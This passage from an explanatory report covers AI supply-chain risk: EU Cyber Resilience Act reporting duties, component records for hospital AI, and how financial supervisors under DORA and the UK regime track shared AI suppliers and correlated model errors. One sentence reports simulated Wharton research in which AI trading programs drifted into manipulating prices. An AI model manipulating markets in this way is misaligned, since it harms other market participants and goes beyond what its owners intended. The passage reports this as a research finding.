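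A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency within 24 hours, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or workaround is available. Severe security incidents have the same first two deadlines, but the final report is due a month after the fuller notice. The manufacturer must also inform affected users. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, these duties cover products already on the market, including ones the manufacturer no longer supports.

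The bill of materials must be machine-readable and cover "at the very least the top-level dependencies". A list that meets this minimum could omit an adapter inside another company's module, just as it could omit Log4j several levels down. Manufacturers do not have to give the list to customers. On request, businesses must tell the authorities who supplied them with a product and, where they have the information, whom they supplied. They must be able to do so for ten years.

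National authorities may also collect bills of materials to assess how far the EU depends on particular components. This could reveal a monoculture that no single institution can see. But the authorities would pass on only anonymised totals, which might show that a library is in half of all products without showing which hospitals to warn.

Much of the hospital's assistant may fall outside the law:

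- Medical devices, including software that counts as one, come under separate EU rules.
- Software that users merely access remotely is generally not a covered product, as Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains. An exception applies when a product needs the remote service to work and the manufacturer is responsible for developing that service.
- Free, open-source components are outside the manufacturer's duties if their makers do not earn money from them. Hosting such a component on a public repository does not by itself count as selling it.

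A company that builds a free adapter into a covered product still has to check it and handle its security flaws. The manufacturer's internal build pipeline does not count as part of the product, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), but an attack that could put malicious code into the product is a reportable incident. The European Commission's July 2026 guidance on such questions is not binding (Jones Day, 2026).

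The reporting duty concerns security. If the adapter misreads doses and no attacker is involved, the Act does not require a 24-hour warning, no matter how many hospitals use the adapter.

### Whether the records are only paperwork

A company could satisfy an auditor with records that would be useless in an emergency. A sceptic can point to the thousands of generated lists with empty descriptions, and to a law that lets suppliers keep their lists private.

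Provenance records can save time when people use them. Maven Central's dependency records let Google count the packages affected by Log4j within a week, whereas Oligo had to find the ShadowMQ flaw project by project. After the attacks on LiteLLM, an institution with a lock file and a log of its installations could check, without examining every machine, whether it had received a malicious version.

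The records also save work at institutions that do not have the faulty component. Suppose each of the 50 hospitals has 40 AI components, and recording the version, fingerprint, parent and location of each takes ten minutes. Recording them all would take about 333 hours. If testing an assistant for the dosing fault takes two working days, or 16 hours, then without the records the 30 unaffected hospitals would spend 480 hours finding out that they had nothing to fix. On these figures, the records would save more time in one recall than they took to create, before counting any patients they protect. Keeping them current takes more time, but they can also be used in the next recall.

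A hospital can test its records with a drill. Someone picks a component at random, announces that it is faulty, and times how long the staff take to find every system that contains it. The drill should sometimes use a component inside a purchased product, to test whether the supplier answers.

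## How financial supervisors treat common AI suppliers

A bank can learn from good records which suppliers it depends on, but not how many of its rivals depend on the same ones. Financial supervisors can find this out by asking every bank the same questions and combining the answers. They developed this approach for cloud companies and other technology suppliers, and are now working out how well it suits AI.

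### A supplier that stops and a model that is wrong

Suppose ten banks use one company's model to decide on loans to small businesses. If the company's servers fail, none of the ten can process applications with the model. Everybody notices within minutes, and a bank with a backup supplier can carry on.

Now suppose the servers work but the model underestimates how often restaurants fail to repay. All ten banks lend too much to restaurants, and they may not notice for two years, until the loans go bad at every bank at once. A backup supplier doesn't help if it runs the same model. In April 2025, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* warned that common weaknesses in widely used models could cause many firms to misjudge the same risks.

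Similar models can damage financial markets even when they are right. Suppose 20 funds will each sell £50 million of a company's bonds when their model rates the company as risky, and the market can absorb £200 million of sales a day without a sharp fall in price. If the funds use different models that reach that rating at different times over ten trading days, sales average £100 million a day. If all the funds use the same model, they try to sell £1 billion on the same day. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee gave a related warning in November 2026 that AI agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments even if each agent did what its owner intended, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

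### What supervisors want to measure

The Financial Stability Board coordinates the work of financial authorities from the world's major economies. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) proposes dozens of indicators, of which these are the most relevant to correlated failure:

| Question | Proposed indicator | Difficulty |
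|---|---|---|
| How much AI comes from outside? | Share of AI applications that third parties supply | Banks classify adapted models differently |
| Would a failure matter? | Number of critical AI services, and of major institutions that rely on them | Authorities mostly depend on the institutions' own judgement |
| Do many services depend on one supplier? | Number of critical services behind one supplier or a closely connected group | Suppliers have suppliers of their own |
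| Could banks switch? | Cost and performance of rival services, and time needed to change | Few authorities seem to study this in depth |
| Might models err together? | Number of institutions using each popular model or source of training data | Sharing a model does not prove that errors coincide |
| Does AI make prices move together? | Statistical links between AI use and price movements | Other causes are hard to rule out |

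The last two rows are only proxies for correlated behaviour. Stress tests or observations of how AI models interact would measure it directly, but the Board reports that no such measures are available yet.

Authorities also lack much of the data for the simpler indicators. In early 2025 the Board surveyed its members and received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Most collected some data on AI, but fewer than half did so every year, and none more than once a year. Few collected any data on correlated markets. Just over half of their industry surveys were voluntary, so firms with something to hide could decline to answer, and the surveys were generally not sent to the AI suppliers themselves.

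Differences in classification can hide a shared base model. When banks buy a model and fine-tune it, some report the result as a third-party model and others as their own, so two banks with the same base model could appear in different categories.

### The latest British figures

Some of the most detailed data come from surveys that the Bank of England runs with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers. The newest is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms rated as highly material, up from 35% in 2024. The total number of highly material systems also rose, so the number from outside suppliers must have grown by more than half (53/35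 is about 1.5). Some of that growth could reflect a change in which firms answered the survey.

Only 24% of firms claimed deep knowledge of third-party AI systems, compared with 77% for systems they had built themselves. Most firms (81%) relied on vendors' assurances and contracts.

The supply is also concentrated. Three suppliers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of Financial Times reporting. About 100 firms completed the full survey, using self-reported data. In the 2024 survey, the three most-mentioned model suppliers made up 44% of those that firms named, up from 18% two years earlier. These figures count relationships and mentions, so they don't show how much work each supplier does or what would happen if it stopped.

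### The EU's procedure for critical suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial institutions since January 17, 2025. It gives EU authorities direct oversight of the most important technology suppliers, including ones that are not financial companies.

The procedure begins with a register. Every institution must list its contracts for technology services and mark those that support critical or important functions. For these, it must also list the main subcontractors. As ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains, the EU's banking, insurance and securities authorities collected the registers and used them to assess which suppliers were critical. DORA sets out four criteria:

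- how badly financial services would suffer if the supplier had a large-scale failure
- how important its clients are to the financial system
- how far those clients rely on it for critical or important functions, directly or through subcontractors
- how hard it would be to replace

A company that provides training videos to 3,000 small insurers would probably not qualify, because insurers can pay claims without the videos. A company that processes payments for only five banks might qualify if those banks are the largest in Europe and would need a year to switch to another provider.

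A supplier has six weeks to object before the European Supervisory Authorities make a final decision on whether to list it as critical. The authorities published their first list, with 19 suppliers, on November 18, 2025. It covers cloud companies, data centres, networks and specialists in financial technology, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025). PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* lists Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, among others. None of the 19 is mainly a developer of AI models, although the large cloud companies sell access to such models.

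Each supplier on the list has a Lead Overseer, which is one of the three EU authorities (outlined in RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*). The overseer can demand information, inspect the supplier and recommend changes. The supplier has 60 days to agree to follow a recommendation or explain why it will not. If it withholds information or obstructs an inspection, the overseer can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months.

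The overseer can't impose that penalty just because a supplier rejects a recommendation. As a last resort, national authorities can order banks to suspend or end their use of the service. This threat is hard to carry out, since one reason the supplier is on the list is that its clients would struggle to replace it.

### The British regime

Britain's regime for critical third parties came into force on January 1, 2025. As its first anniversary approached, MLex's *UK 'critical third parties' regime to mark one year* reported that no company had been designated, despite warnings from lawmakers. On July 10, 2026, the Treasury announced the first four designations, covering the British or European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. Oversight began three days later.

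| | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Who names suppliers | The three EU authorities | The Treasury, after consulting the supplier and the regulators |
| Test | Four criteria, applied to data from the registers | Whether failure or disruption could threaten the financial system's stability or confidence in it |
| Suppliers in the first group | 19 | 4 |
| Main powers | Information, inspections and recommendations | Information, investigations and binding rules |

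Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* describes the British test for designating suppliers. Britain has designated fewer suppliers so far, but its regulators can make rules that a supplier must follow (HM Treasury, 2024). The law does not limit the number of suppliers that can be designated, and Lewis Silkin expects more designations (*UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime*, 2026).

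The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* explains that the regulators oversee only the systemic services a supplier provides to finance, and that each financial firm remains responsible for the risks from its own suppliers. A bank therefore can't treat a supplier's designation as proof that the supplier is safe.

### What a register of contracts misses

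Registers work best for services that institutions pay for. Many AI components cost nothing, and institutions can use them without signing a contract.

| Component | What a register of contracts would probably show |
|---|---|
| Model hosted by a cloud company | The supplier, but not necessarily the model or its version |
| Vendor's loan-scoring service | The vendor, but not necessarily the base model inside |
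| Free gateway library | Nothing |
| Copied prompt or agent skill | Nothing |
| Base model downloaded free of charge | Nothing |

When attackers compromised LiteLLM in 2026, for instance, supervisors could not have used such registers to identify the banks running its free version. The Financial Stability Board points out that institutions have little recourse if an open-source library contains a serious bug, and that they often depend on pre-trained models without a formal contract.

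Suppose four of ten banks buy loan scoring from one vendor, three buy it from another, and three run their own models. The combined registers would show that no vendor serves more than four banks. But if both vendors and two of the three banks with their own models started from the same free base model, nine of the ten banks depend on it.

Supervisors could ask every bank for the base model and version behind each important system. The answers would supply the Board's proposed count of institutions using each popular model. A bank with good component records could answer for its own systems, but it would have to ask vendors about the systems they supply.

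Running a downloaded model can reduce the danger of simultaneous outages while increasing the danger of shared errors. The Board notes that such models can reduce dependence on particular suppliers, because a bank can run them on its own computers. Ten banks that do this no longer stop together when a cloud company fails, but they may still misjudge the same restaurants, and their registers no longer list the shared model.

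Both regimes also focus on whether services are secure and keep running. Supervisors check the quality of lending decisions separately, usually one bank at a time. Ten banks whose models share a small error could each pass such a check because the error is tolerable at a single bank, even though it may be dangerous if all ten make it.

### Evidence that AI systems act alike

In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board found little empirical evidence that correlations caused by AI affect market outcomes. It cites one study of real markets, by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, which compared trading during ChatGPT outages with trading at other times. Outages were associated with differences in trading volume, how much returns varied, and the gap between buying and selling prices. This is good evidence that many investors use ChatGPT and that outages affect markets, but it does not establish that ChatGPT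 leads investors to make the same trades, let alone the same mistakes.

Most of the other evidence comes from simulations. The Financial Times, as summarised by 凤凰网, describes research at the Wharton School in which trading programs drifted into manipulating prices. The programs did not communicate, but each kept responding to the others' trades. In the experiments described earlier, which also used simulated markets, capable models from different companies behaved more alike than weaker models from one company.

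The closest evidence for lending comes from Bommasani and colleagues' experiments with loan records, described earlier. The results show how shared data could make lenders' errors coincide, but they don't measure how often this happens in practice, because the researchers trained the models themselves.

Other warnings rest on argument and analogy. *Model Monoculture Risk* (2026) offers a framework and a qualitative index for judging how similar the AI systems in a financial market are. One of its examples is the 2010 "flash crash", when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. The crash is a reasonable warning about fast automated trading, but it happened long before banks used language models. The paper's most useful argument is that regulation could itself lead more banks to use the same AI systems. Banks that face strict rules on credit scoring may all buy the same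 ready-made products because those come with the required paperwork.

Evidence is lacking partly because financial firms give their AI little freedom. Business Quarter reports that 80% of the firms that answered the 2026 British survey in full used agents to support human decisions, but only 2% used agents with broad autonomy. Fewer than 10% expected agents to carry out trades within a year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own. Calm markets today are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if firms removed those limits. Human approval does not guarantee that firms decide independently, since traders at different firms may all accept advice from the same model.

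In April 2026 the Bank of England rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach. It described tests of whether AI agents would herd, meaning trade in the same direction at once (Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026)). Its Project Logos, run with the Bank for International Settlements, puts AI agents in charge of investments in simulated markets. Such tests can reveal how agents might come to act together, but the results depend on how closely the simulated agents resemble the ones firms will use.

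Supervisors could test lending more directly by giving every bank the same set of past loan applications with known outcomes. They already do something similar in stress tests, where every bank calculates its losses under the same imagined recession. Suppose five banks' models each approve 10% of the loans that later went bad. If the models erred independently, all five would approve about 1 in 100,000 of those loans. If all five approve the same 3%, their errors coincide 3,000 times as often as they would by chance. Even unrelated models would all miss some defaults that no model could have foreseen, so supervisors should also compare banks that share a base model with banks that do not.

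### Whether large suppliers are safer

The Financial Stability Board does not treat concentration as harmful in itself. It notes that well-resourced suppliers can improve institutions' security and resilience, while using too many suppliers can make systems too complex to manage well. It adds that institutions often have to choose between another company's generative AI model and none at all, because building their own would cost too much.

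Small suppliers may also be less independent than they look. Suppose ten banks each use a different small AI company, and all ten companies rent computers from the same cloud provider. In any month, the cloud has a 0.1% chance of failing, and each company has a 1% chance of failing on its own. Alternatively, all ten banks could use one large AI company that runs on the same cloud and has a 0.2% chance of failing on its own.

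| | Ten small suppliers | One large supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a particular bank loses the service in a month | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Chance that all ten lose it together | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Each bank loses the service about a quarter as often with the large supplier as with the small ones, but all ten banks lose it together three times as often. Supervisors might still prefer the small suppliers for a service that approves payments, because banks rely on payments from one another and a joint failure could leave even healthy businesses short of cash.

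A large supplier is also easier to supervise than ten small ones, which would need ten inspections and might each be too small to count as critical. Supervisors can ask it to make joint failures less likely, for example by giving a new version of a model to one bank in ten before the rest. This would limit the damage from faults that appear quickly, but would help less with slow ones. If the new version misjudges the risk of lending to restaurants, the other banks will probably have installed it long before the first loan goes bad.
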